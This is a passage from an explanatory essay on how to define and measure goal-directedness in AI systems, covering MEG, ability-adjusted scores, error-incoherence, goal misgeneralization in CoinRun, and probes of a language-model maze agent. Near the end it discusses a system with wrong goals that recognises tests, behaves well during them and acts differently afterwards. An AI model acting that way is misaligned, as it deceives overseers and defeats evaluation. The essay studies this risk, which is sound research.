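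Orseau and colleagues count it as an advantage that the observer's initial bias fades as the record gets longer. A measure of confidence should work this way, but any difference in degree between two mice also fades.

Dividing the logarithm of the odds by the number of steps gives information about degree. In the gridworld, the roundabout journey to the blue balloon favoured the agent explanation by 11.5 nats over 66 steps, or 0.17 nats per step. The direct journey to the magenta balloon favoured it by only 6.9 nats, but this is a higher rate if the journey took fewer than 40 steps. It probably did, since the shortest route even to the hard-to-reach blue balloon was only 36 steps.

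### Adding up and dividing

MEG grows with the number of decisions in a problem, but not with the number of times we observe that problem, because it is an average over what the policy does. Suppose a mouse makes four separate choices, with a coin toss deciding where the cheese is each time, and goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. It scores $4 \times 0.193 = 0.77$ nats, more than the 0.69 of a perfect mouse that chooses only once. We could equally describe the same behaviour as four runs of a one-choice problem, and then it would score 0.19.

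This is reasonable for a measure of evidence, which is how *Measuring Goal-Directedness* interprets the score. A larger problem gives the system more opportunities to show that it isn't acting at random. But if we want to know which mouse pursues cheese more strongly, we have to normalise the score. The table compares three possible divisors: the number of decisions, the highest score that any policy could get for any goal ($\sum_t \ln n_t$), and the score of the best policy for this goal.

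| Mouse | MEG (nats) | Per decision | Share of the maximum | Share of the best policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fork, always right | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| One fork, right four times in five | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Four separate forks, right four times in five | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Four dead ends, cheese in one, always finds it | 1.39 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| Four dead ends, cheese in three, always finds some | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 1 |
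| Ten forks, of which only one affects the cheese, always right there | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 1 |

Dividing by the number of decisions puts the first three mice in the right order. But the last mouse, which never misses the cheese, scores less per decision than a mouse that misses one time in five, because nine of its ten forks are irrelevant and lower its average. The result is also hard to compare between a mouse and a chess program, because the number of decisions depends on how finely we divide up time, and a choice between ten options can contribute more than a choice between two.

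Dividing by the maximum adjusts for the number of options but not for irrelevant decisions or easy goals. A mouse that always finds cheese when three of the four dead ends have some scores only 0.21. The division also removes information about how much evidence there is, because a perfect choice at one fork and a perfect route through a thousand forks both score 1.

Dividing by the best policy's score gives every perfect mouse a 1, however easy its task, so it comes closest to measuring strength. But the result is undefined in an empty maze, where both scores are 0. In the maze with cheese at three of the four dead ends, a mouse that always goes to the dead end without cheese gets 1.39 nats, 4.8 times the best policy's score. We also need to know the best policy's score, and nobody knows it for chess.

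The difficulty of reaching a goal has to count towards our confidence that an agent has that goal, but not towards how strongly the agent wants it, because a mouse may want cheese just as much where it is easy to find.

### Bad noses and idle mice

None of these divisions corrects for ability. Two mice might both reach the cheese 80 per cent of the time. One has a blocked nose that indicates the correct side four times in five, and it always follows its nose. The other has a perfect nose but follows it in only three runs out of five and picks a side at random in the rest. Both score 0.19 nats, although only the first mouse is doing as well as it can.

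We can correct for a limit on the senses within MEG by describing the situation in terms of what the mouse smells rather than where the cheese is. Always following the smell is then the single best policy for the mouse with the blocked nose, so its score rises to the full 0.69, while the idle mouse stays at 0.19. This kind of correction doesn't help with the absent-minded driver. We have already included the driver's lack of memory, and the score is still 0 because the best policy is random.

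This correction is much harder to make for a language model. Its failures may come from poor arithmetic or poor planning, and we don't know how to write those down as a list of things it can sense. As *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also notes, a model that consistently fails may lack the ability rather than the goal.

### Measuring the ability separately

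Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, take a more direct approach, which is to test the abilities one by one. Their team includes Tom Everitt, who helped to develop MEG, and Rohin Shah. They define goal-directedness as a propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. In simplified notation, their formula is

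$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{V - V_{\text{chance}}}{V_{\text{able}} - V_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $V$ is how well the system does at the task on average, $V_{\text{chance}}$ is how well it would do by acting at random, and $V_{\text{able}}$ is the best average result that anything with its abilities could get. A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities. A score of 0 means it does as well as chance, and a negative score means it does worse. A score above 1 means we have underestimated its abilities.

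The mouse with the blocked nose could do no better than 0.8, so the formula gives it a score of $(0.8-0.5)/(0.8-0.5) = 1$. The idle mouse could always reach the cheese, so it scores $(0.8-0.5)/(1-0.5) = 0.6$, the proportion of runs in which it follows its nose.

The experiments take place in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, which a language model manipulates by typing commands. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of typically 10 per cent, so it has to average several readings to get an accurate height. There are four main tasks:

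- *Information Gathering*: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, without knowing their heights in advance.
- *Cognitive Effort*: given the heights, say how to divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
- *Plan and Execute*: also build the two towers, although a fifth of the actions go wrong at random and a fifth of the updates include an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
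- *Combined*: do all of this without being told the heights.

Separate tests measure how accurately the model estimates a single height, how many arrangements it can generate, how well it evaluates them and picks the best, and how reliably it builds a given arrangement. A simulation then predicts how well the model would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it did in the tests. For Information Gathering, the simulation takes the true heights, adds errors drawn from the height test, and picks the two blocks with the largest resulting heights.

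For example, suppose that the blocks are 6, 8 and 9 centimetres high. A random pair averages 15.3 centimetres and the best pair makes 17. If the errors from the height test would lead the model to choose the best pair nine times in ten and the next best otherwise, its predicted average is 16.8. If its towers actually average 16.2, it scores $(16.2-15.3)/(16.8-15.3)$, or about 0.6. (These figures are invented.)

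### What the language models did

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google DeepMind; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI; and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Newer models from the same companies have since superseded all eight. They also tried models trained to reason at length before answering, but these often invented the environment's replies and so were hard to test systematically. The results are therefore more useful for understanding the method than for assessing current systems.

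Each model attempted each task and each test 30 times for every number of blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on Information Gathering and the Combined task was small enough that it may have been due to chance.

The clearest failure was in measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. Three of the readings were above 10 centimetres, although no block was that tall. The model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it went ahead without doing so and built a poor pair of towers.

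The scores also differed from task performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as their results on separate tests predicted, so they scored very high. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a given arrangement almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but they did no better than the other models at the whole task, so they scored lower.

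The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar on a test of persistence, in which a tower of 15 blocks collapses partway through and the model can rebuild it or give up. This is some evidence that the scores reflect a lasting property of each model, but all the tasks involve stacking blocks. Everitt and colleagues say that hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains would be needed to establish this.

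The effect of encouragement was tested on one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in the Information Gathering task. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than its abilities predicted.

A long conversation can make a model perform worse, which might look like a lack of effort. To check for this, Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the parts of the task one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the task themselves, so the length of the conversation can't fully explain their worse performance on the full task.

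### When the ability test goes wrong

The method assumes that a model tries its best on the short tests. If the idle mouse also ignores its nose in two of five runs of a smelling test, we would conclude that 0.8 is the best it can do and give it a score of 1. Everitt and colleagues argue that short tests require less goal-directedness than long tasks, which is plausible and fits the drop in measurements. But a model that is equally idle on short tests and long tasks would look fully goal-directed.

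A model may also have each separate skill but not see how to combine them. The transcripts suggest that this was rarely the problem, though all the models needed a hint that their first idea for building two towers might not be the best. Everitt and colleagues excluded runs in which a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about a hundred. Smaller models occasionally failed in this way, and excluding those runs could make them look more goal-directed than they were if they failed because they weren't pursuing the goal.

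The formula becomes unreliable when a system's abilities are barely enough to beat chance. Suppose a mouse could at best reach the cheese 52 per cent of the time and actually reaches it 51 per cent of the time. Its score is 0.5, but with only 30 runs the error in each percentage is typically about nine points, so the calculated score could be almost anything.

### Willingness or explanatory advantage

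Under the comparative definition, the degree of goal-directedness is how much better a goal explains behaviour than rival explanations do. Everitt and colleagues measure something somewhat different, namely how willingly a system uses its abilities for a goal someone has given it.

MEG and the new score are related. If we know what a system can do, the hypothesis that it is doing its best to achieve the goal predicts how well it will perform, and a score of 1 means that this prediction is correct. If two systems have the same task and abilities and both perform better than chance, MEG and the new score rank them in the same order, because both measures rise with expected utility.

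But the score depends only on how well the system performs, not on which actions it takes, and chance is again the only point of comparison. A thermostat therefore gets a perfect score, as it does from MEG.

A low score doesn't show that goals explain the behaviour badly. Everitt and colleagues point out that companies may train their models to keep answers short and to finish tasks promptly, and measuring a block ten times conflicts with both. A goal that combines building a tall tower with finishing soon might predict exactly when Gemini 1.5 Pro stops measuring. The model would then be strongly directed towards that compromise, though only weakly towards the tower. Everitt and colleagues compare this with animals, which always balance a goal against saving energy.

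The score is therefore better as a measure of strength once we have other grounds for attributing the goal. It can't provide those grounds.

### Random and systematic failures

When a system falls short of a goal, we can also ask whether it fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this by dividing a model's errors into *bias*, which is consistent from one attempt to the next, and *variance*, which isn't. They call the share of the error due to variance *error-incoherence*. If a system succeeds with probability $p$ in some situation, and we count success as 1 and failure as 0, the average squared error is

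$$1-p = \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

The error-incoherence over several situations is the sum of the variances divided by the total error. Suppose a third mouse has a perfect nose and runs in five different corridors. It always reaches the cheese in four of them and always takes the wrong branch in the fifth. Its error is all bias, while the first two mice make random errors in every corridor.

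| Mouse (each succeeds 80 per cent of the time) | MEG per run (nats) | Use of ability | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked nose, always follows it | 0.19 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Perfect nose, often ignores it | 0.19 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Perfect nose, always wrong in one corridor | 0.19 | 0.6 | 0 |

MEG here describes the situation by the cheese's location. Error-incoherence distinguishes the third mouse, which may have another goal or a false belief about the fifth corridor, from the other two. It gives the first two the same score, so it can't tell weak pursuit of a goal from limited ability.

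Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 attempts at each. In all these settings, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median were substantially more incoherent than the rest but similarly accurate.

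Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less coherent, but this trend was noisy.

One experiment separates having the right goal from pursuing it reliably. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The networks seem to have learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

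This resembles an earlier proposal by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors. According to *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, he suggested that the capability something brings to a goal is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. That fraction is close to what Everitt and colleagues measure, but not to error-incoherence, which concerns only failures.

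RobertM makes a related objection in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. A ratio does not measure the size of the error, so a system with tiny errors can count as highly incoherent, while a rock counts as extremely coherent. Under the formula above, a mouse that improves from five successes in ten to nine in ten in every corridor goes from an error-incoherence of 0.5 to 0.9, although it now pursues the cheese much more reliably.

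Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to fail by behaving inconsistently than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle this. Hägele and colleagues also believe that none of the tasks rewarded anything much different from what was intended, which limits what we can infer from them. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models become more capable, and a system could then pursue the wrong goal very strongly.

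## Behaviour alone or inner workings too

Every measure of goal-directedness in the previous sections gives the same score to two systems that act alike, whatever goes on inside them. In 2020, Adam Shimi argued that a definition should do this, though it may look like a mistake because we usually think of a goal as something inside a system that causes its behaviour.

### Shimi's argument and the replies

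Shimi began with what alignment researchers want to use the notion for. They want to know whether an AI system must be goal-directed to compete with other systems, and whether a less goal-directed system would be safer. His argument has four steps:

1. Whether a system is safe and competitive depends only on its behaviour.
2. We want to predict safety and competitiveness from goal-directedness.
3. If goal-directedness also depended on inner structure, two systems could be equally safe and competitive but differ in goal-directedness, which would spoil the prediction.
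4. So goal-directedness should depend only on behaviour.

Behaviour here means everything the system would do in every possible environment, which is far more than anyone could observe. Shimi thought that inner workings were still relevant in practice. We often have a program's source code but only a small sample of its behaviour, and we can use the code to work out what the program would do elsewhere. On his view, the code helps us measure goal-directedness but doesn't define it.

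One reader compared goal-directedness to anger. Knowing that somebody is angry helps us predict whether they will start a fight, but one of two equally angry people may be too tired to fight. Anger is also hard to define by behaviour, since people can pretend to be angry. Shimi answered that if someone acts exactly the same in every situation whether they are angry or pretending, the difference doesn't matter for predicting whether they will throw a punch.

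Another reader objected to the logic of the argument. For example, a smoke alarm responds only to the smoke that reaches it. We can predict whether it will go off from whether there is a fire, but it doesn't follow that a fire is just a pattern of smoke. Fire causes smoke, and goals might cause behaviour in the same way. The same reader thought the main reason to understand goals was to say what people want, and for that purpose it is much less obvious that only behaviour matters.

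Shimi accepted that his argument, as stated, probably failed, but he still wanted to assign the same goal-directedness to any two systems with the same complete behaviour. One of his critics believed nobody could build two generally intelligent systems that always acted alike but thought in substantially different ways, so such pairs were too far from experience to shape our concepts.

He later argued more modestly that we care about goal-directedness because of a range of behaviours, such as resisting correction, and that we need to understand that range better. Even a structural definition, he argued, would have to pick out structures that produce those behaviours. He also did not object to attributing thoughts to a system, as long as we base the attributions on its behaviour and circumstances, as Dennett does. For Shimi, the open question was whether anyone could describe the range precisely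 enough.

Those who define goal-directedness by behaviour alone and those who also consider inner workings disagree less than it first seemed, since both want to know what a system will do in situations nobody has tried.

### The lookup table

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah compares two players of noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and looks ahead to find the best move. The other has a table that lists a move for every position. They play identically until we reverse the rules, so that anyone who gets three in a row loses. The player that looks ahead is still unbeatable, while the one with the table keeps completing rows and loses.

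The two players act differently under the reversed rules, so Shimi could count the player that looks ahead as more goal-directed without examining its inner workings. The example therefore supports the structural view less than it seems to. Testing his view requires a larger table, with moves for the reversed game and for every other rule we might try, so that no experiment could distinguish its behaviour from that of the player that looks ahead.

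Such a table is easy to make for noughts and crosses. Each of the nine squares is empty or has one of two symbols, so there are at most $3^9 = 19{,}683$ positions per set of rules. Making one for an animal is impossible, because even a mouse that sensed only 100 yes-or-no features of its surroundings would need $2^{100}$ rows, more than $10^{30}$, just to respond to the present moment. If a system of ordinary size keeps pursuing the same goal in new situations, we can be fairly sure that it isn't using a complete table.

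The comparative definition counts the complete table as being as goal-directed as the player that looks ahead, because "it wants to win" explains either one's moves far more briefly than a list would. A commenter on Shah's post made this less strange by suggesting that goal-directed behaviour went into making the table. If a table has 1,000 rows, each with one good option and one bad, the probability of filling it correctly by chance is $2^{-1000}$, so something must have worked out the moves. Shah agreed that some goal picks out these moves from all the possible ones, but added that the goal need not be inside the system.

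Knowing a system's structure clearly helps when the system is a partial lookup table or another incomplete imitation. *Behavior versus structure* defends the structural view by arguing that agent-like behaviour on some inputs may not continue on others, while a system's physical mechanism determines its response to every input. This is true, but the further claim that agent-like structure implies agent-like behaviour in general is too strong, since a planner with a badly wrong map may behave less sensibly than a simple reflex.

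### The coin at the end of the level

Two goals can fit the same behaviour until conditions change. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021, published at ICML 2022) describes an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to get there competently. When the researchers put the coin in a random place, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

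"It wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the right-hand end" explain the training behaviour equally well, so watching the agent complete 100,000 training levels would not change the odds between them. Watching it on levels where the coin has been moved would change them quickly. To use invented figures, suppose that after running past the coin, the agent would turn back nine times in ten if it wanted the coin, but only once in ten if it wanted to reach the end. Each time it stays at the end, the odds that it wants to reach the end rise by a factor of nine, so five such levels would take them from even to about 59,000 to 1.

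The researchers distinguish this from a failure of ability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end. In the moved-coin levels, the agent still jumps over obstacles and reaches the end. So if we had watched it train and concluded that it wanted the coin, we would have been right that it was goal-directed but wrong about its goal. In another experiment, the agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

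The agent's success rate alone can be misleading about whether it wants the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels in the same way, and it collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A baseline that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right collected it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin is often in the way. The researchers think the trained agent's small lead may come from avoiding monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck. In one level, the trained agent had the coin in view behind it but kept jumping against the right-hand wall. An agent trained by another method went back for the coin in the same situation.

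More varied training changes which goal the agent learns. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin placed randomly in the last fifth of each level, and the resulting agent collected coins anywhere in the level. The coin was no longer always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that only ran to the end would have missed some coins.

None of this refutes Shimi, because complete behaviour includes what the agent would do if somebody moved the coin. He remarked in a comment on another post that different mechanisms that seem to behave the same usually do so only in the environments that somebody has tried. But the evidence does show that a score from one set of environments may not indicate which goal explains behaviour in another.

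### Two nearly identical mice

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges that MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour only in the situations that actually arise. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the end, so a policy that runs to the end would score equally well for reaching the coin and for reaching the end. If the coin is moved and the policy still runs to the end, its score for reaching the coin falls.

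Two policies that agree almost everywhere can have very different scores, even if the environment doesn't change. Suppose two mice come to a pair of doors. The left door leads to ten forks in a row. At each fork, the mouse can smell a piece of cheese down one branch, and both branches lead on to the next fork. The right door leads to ten forks without any cheese, and then to a machine that hands out five pieces whatever the mouse has done. Both mice would find the cheese at every fork behind the left door. They differ only at the doors, where one always goes left and the other always goes right.

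We can score both mice against the goal of getting as many pieces as possible. The mouse that goes left gets all ten. It makes the single best choice at each of 11 two-way decisions, so it scores $11 \ln 2$, or 7.6 nats. The mouse that goes right gets five pieces, which is also the average for a mouse that chooses at random, so it scores 0. With 100 forks behind each door and 50 pieces from the machine, the scores would be 70 and 0. Yet if we carried the second mouse through the left door, it would do just as well as the first.

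The score is 0 because the mouse never reaches the situations in which it would show its skill. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests that we might find a system's "true" goals by intervening, for example by carrying the mouse through the other door. A spurious goal would predict behaviour in the original conditions, but only a true one would still predict it after the intervention. The paper leaves this to future work, but refers to an existing definition of agents based on interventions.

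### If actions had different effects

That definition comes from *Discovering Agents*, where Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is, roughly, a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. They describe this as the first formal causal definition of agents, and they use it to derive an algorithm that discovers from data which parts of a system are agents. They also show how to translate between ordinary causal models and *influence diagrams*, which mark some variables as decisions and others as utilities.

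We can apply the idea to the thermostat by connecting its switch to an air conditioner instead of a boiler. In a cold room, the thermostat still closes the switch, even though this now makes the room colder, and it never changes its rule. It has the highest possible MEG when it controls a boiler, but it fails this test. For the mouse, we could build tunnels that lead from each entrance to the branch on the opposite side. A mouse that wants cheese and knows about the tunnels will start using the entrance on the side away from the smell, while a mouse that only turns towards the smell will keep ending up in the wrong branch.

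The tunnels, like the obstacles in the mouse's corridor, let us compare a goal with a fixed rule without looking inside the mouse. The test requires observing behaviour under a wider range of conditions, including ones that would never arise unless we created them.

It isn't always clear what counts as adapting, though. The mouse has no reason to change entrances until it finds out about the tunnels, so we have to decide how much it may learn before we test it. This choice matters even more for a trained network. If we swap the game's left and right controls, a network that has stopped learning will probably run into the wrong wall. If training continues, it may well adapt. The thermostat would adapt too if we counted the engineer who maintains it as part of the system.

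### Clean and messy goal-directedness

To look for goals inside a system, we need some idea of what a goal would look like there. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* applies the comparative definition to mechanisms. A system is mechanistically goal-directed if a goal explains its internal structure better than other explanations do. Roughly, we should be able to separate the system into a fairly compact goal and a process that pursues it. The post conjectures that systems that behave as if they have goals will also have this structure, if the goals are complicated enough and the environments diverse enough. It leaves open whether a large collection of rules of thumb could perform as well.

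Joe Carlsmith draws a similar distinction in his report *Scheming AIs*. He calls goal-directedness *clean* if a system has something like a slot for its goal and a separate engine for pursuing it. The engine includes a model of the world and an ability to work out which actions lead to which results. Goal-directedness is *messy* if it emerges from a tangle of impulses, desires and rules of thumb that become active in particular situations. In a messy system, it is hard to separate the goal from beliefs or abilities.

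Carlsmith suspects people are somewhere in between. We can reason about how to do a task we have never done before, which suggests a reusable engine. But someone may not want a biscuit until they pass the jar, then find they have taken one without deciding to. An experienced bond trader may do better by instinct than by reasoning about every trade, but those instincts would fail in another market. More varied environments favour explicit reasoning, and a need for speed in a narrow range of situations favours rules of thumb.

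His example of two applicants for a job on a factory farm shows that values and abilities can be hard to separate. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals but enjoys the work. They are equally intelligent and fit, but Bob will probably do the job worse because the animals' distress upsets him. We couldn't give Bob Fred's goal without also changing how well Bob works.

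The comparative definition does not require a separate goal inside the system, a requirement that would exclude many messy systems, perhaps including people. Bennett's unity condition even favours systems with many separate mechanisms. But messiness affects how far we can rely on a goal-based explanation. We can put another goal into a clean system's engine and predict what it will do, while a messy system's rules of thumb may stop serving its goal when conditions change. Carlsmith regards the difference as a spectrum and points out that messy systems can still seek power, as people do.

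### Reading goals from small and large networks

Researchers have tried training a second, usually smaller network to detect goals inside a neural network. Xu and Rivera did this with versions of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, that they trained on maths problems. In the *dense* version, every *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text counted towards the model's score, while in the *sparse* version only one random token did. A classifier then learned to distinguish the versions by their *activations*, the numbers a network computes between its input and output.

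Xu and Rivera compare these versions because of their earlier definition. If only a few states in an environment bring a reward, a policy has to plan many steps ahead to reach them, so they treat policies trained on sparse rewards as more goal-directed. They tested the classifier on models trained on a different set of maths problems, which the classifier had never seen. It correctly gave the highest probability of sparse training to models scored on one token, a lower probability to models scored on ten, and the lowest to models scored on all tokens. They describe the evidence as preliminary.

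However, it is doubtful that the classifier detects goals. If each token is equally likely to be the one that counts, the sparse score equals the dense score on average but is noisier. Both versions learn to predict the next token, and neither has to plan further ahead to do so. The classifier may therefore detect how much feedback a model received. To test whether it detects goal-directedness, we would need models that we already knew, on other grounds, to differ in goal-directedness.

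*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* tests whether a network's task can be read from its weights, the numbers fixed by training. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of random points with a straight boundary, but the clouds had different positions and spreads in each task. They then trained probes, which are classifiers that read information from inside another network, to identify each network's task from its raw weights. Neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance.

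Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. For example, a two-layer network that multiplies its input by 6 could have the weights 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or −2 and −3. One that multiplies its input by 5 could have the weights 2 and 2.5. The product of the weights distinguishes the two networks, but no single weight does.

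In the same case, the information was there in the product, so a probe that failed to find it may have needed more examples or a better way to combine the weights. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that their probes may be to blame, though they think this is less likely because both kinds failed. We could also identify the task easily by giving each network some points and seeing how it sorts them. Sorting points is a "goal" only in a weak sense, since nothing the network does affects what happens next. One negative result with 1,000 tiny networks is a good reason not to expect a goal to be visible in raw weights, but it isn't much evidence about whether activations contain one, or about larger networks that choose actions.

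They also offer an argument that doesn't depend on the experiment. A mouse might learn to search for cheese while representing it only as something yellow. Cheese is then the mouse's goal partly because of a fact about its surroundings, that the yellow things there are cheese. Finding "yellow" in the mouse's brain would not be enough to tell us its goal.

### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, presented at ICML in 2026, studies both an agent's behaviour and its activations. The agent is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. It receives a complete text map of a grid and moves one square at a time towards a goal square. The grids are 7 to 15 squares on each side and range from open rooms to mazes.

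The first experiment changed the grids without making them harder, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, exchanging rows and columns, or swapping the start and the goal. Across 300 pairs of original and changed grids, there was no statistically significant difference in how well the agent did. This doesn't exclude small differences, but an agent that had learned only to go right would have failed badly, as the CoinRun agent did when the coin moved.

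Other grids contained a key. When the agent needed the key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When there was no door and the key was useless, the agent still collected it in 17.0 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. With two equally short routes, it collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. The researchers suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games and doesn't always suppress the association. We can explain most of what the agent does by assuming that its goal is to reach the goal square, but we can predict its mistakes better if we also assume that it is somewhat attracted to keys.

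They then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations just before it began to reason about its move. The probes classified each square as agent, goal, wall or empty. A small non-linear network was right for about 70 per cent of squares, and for 75.7 per cent in 11 by 11 grids. A linear probe was right for only 39.1 per cent in those grids. The non-linear probe located the agent and the goal well but tended to mark several neighbouring squares too. Its best guesses were less than two squares out on average, even in the largest grids. Walls were less distinct in the reconstructed maps.

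With a decoded map, we can check whether a mistaken move made sense given how the model seemed to represent the grid. The table shows how often the agent's moves were the best available on the real grid, and how often they were the best on the decoded map. The last column shows how many of its mistakes on the real grid would have been the best moves on the decoded map.

| Side of grid | Best on the real grid (%) | Best on the decoded map (%) | Mistakes that fit the decoded map (%) |
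|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| 9 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 42.4 |
| 11 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| 13 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 64.5 |
| 15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |

On average, 57.9 per cent of the mistakes fit the decoded map. The researchers infer that a substantial share of failures comes from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. We lacked this kind of evidence for the mouse that might have had a false belief about the cheese. But some mistakes would fit a wrong map by chance. If three moves are wrong on the real grid and one of them is best on the decoded map, a random mistake fits the decoded map a third of the time.

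The real grid also predicts the moves slightly better overall (86.9 per cent) than the decoded map does (82.5 per cent). If the map showed exactly what the model believed, we would expect the map to predict them better. The researchers think it did worse because they reduced a blurred picture to one position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions, the decoded maps fitted more moves than the real grid did. But allowing more candidates makes almost any move easier to fit, just as we could explain any turn by choosing a new belief for each run.

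Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. The best version got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Before reasoning, it got all of the next five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, or about 22 of the 300 test runs. Random guessing would do so about once in a thousand attempts. But guessing that the agent will keep going the same way would also do better than random guessing, so the figures for longer sequences are only weak evidence of a plan. After reasoning, the next few moves were easier to read from the model, while the map and the longer sequences were harder.

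A map can be readable from the activations even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether the model used the map, the researchers ran it on two versions of a grid, with the agent or the goal in a different place, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers copied all layers at once, either where the text describes the grid or just before the model gives its move. The study therefore leaves open whether the maps cause the behaviour. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have a goal from those with a mechanism that stores one.

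### More data for the same comparison

Inner evidence doesn't replace the comparison between explanations. "These activations represent the goal" is itself an explanation, and it has to do better than "these activations reflect the amount of feedback" or "the probe worked it out for itself". What we find inside a system is more data for the explanations to account for. If $I$ is a record of what we have measured inside, we can extend the earlier sum to

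$$L(E) + L(B, I \mid E)$$

If we opened up the complete lookup table, the best explanation of what we found would still include the goal. Listing, say, 1,000 stored moves takes 1,000 bits. Describing them as "the moves that a good search for cheese would choose, worked out in advance" might take 56 bits: 6 for the goal, 40 for the search, and 10 to say that the results are stored. But we would now expect the system to fail in any situation that has no row in the table, which we couldn't have predicted from its behaviour so far.

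Researchers could have used inner evidence to decide between the CoinRun agent's two possible goals before anyone moved the coin. If probes could find the right-hand wall in its activations but not the coin, that would have been strong evidence against the coin being its goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes using MEG in a similar way, to test utility functions that depend on a network's hidden states as well as the state of the world. It describes behavioural methods as more practical for now, because research into what algorithms networks have learned is still at an early stage.

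Moving the coin was easy, so nobody needed to look inside the system in that case. That would not hold for a system that could recognise when it was being tested. According to the 2026 study of GPT-OSS-20B, a system with the wrong goals might behave well because doing so serves those goals. Such a system could behave like a harmless one in every test and act differently afterwards. Shimi's definition would distinguish the two because their complete behaviour would differ, but no test that the system recognised would reveal the difference.

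## Whether the answer depends on the observer

An observer who knew everything about a system might not need goals to explain its behaviour. In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines Martians who can predict what people will do by calculating the movements of every particle, as easily as an engineer predicts a thermostat. We explain the mouse by its goal partly because we can't do the physics of its brain. If the Martians can, the mouse would apparently be pursuing cheese for us but not for them, which would make goal-directedness a fact about the explainer.

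### What the Martians would miss

Dennett replies that the Martians would overlook something real. His example is a stockbroker who orders shares by telephone. The Martians could predict every movement of the broker's fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the market would have reacted the same way. Martians who didn't notice this would have missed a pattern in what people do.

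In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data takes fewer bits than sending it piece by piece, whether or not anybody ever finds that description. For example, a picture made of 900 dots might show five black bars on a white background, with some dots changed at random. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, so it contains a real pattern if some description of it takes fewer than 900.

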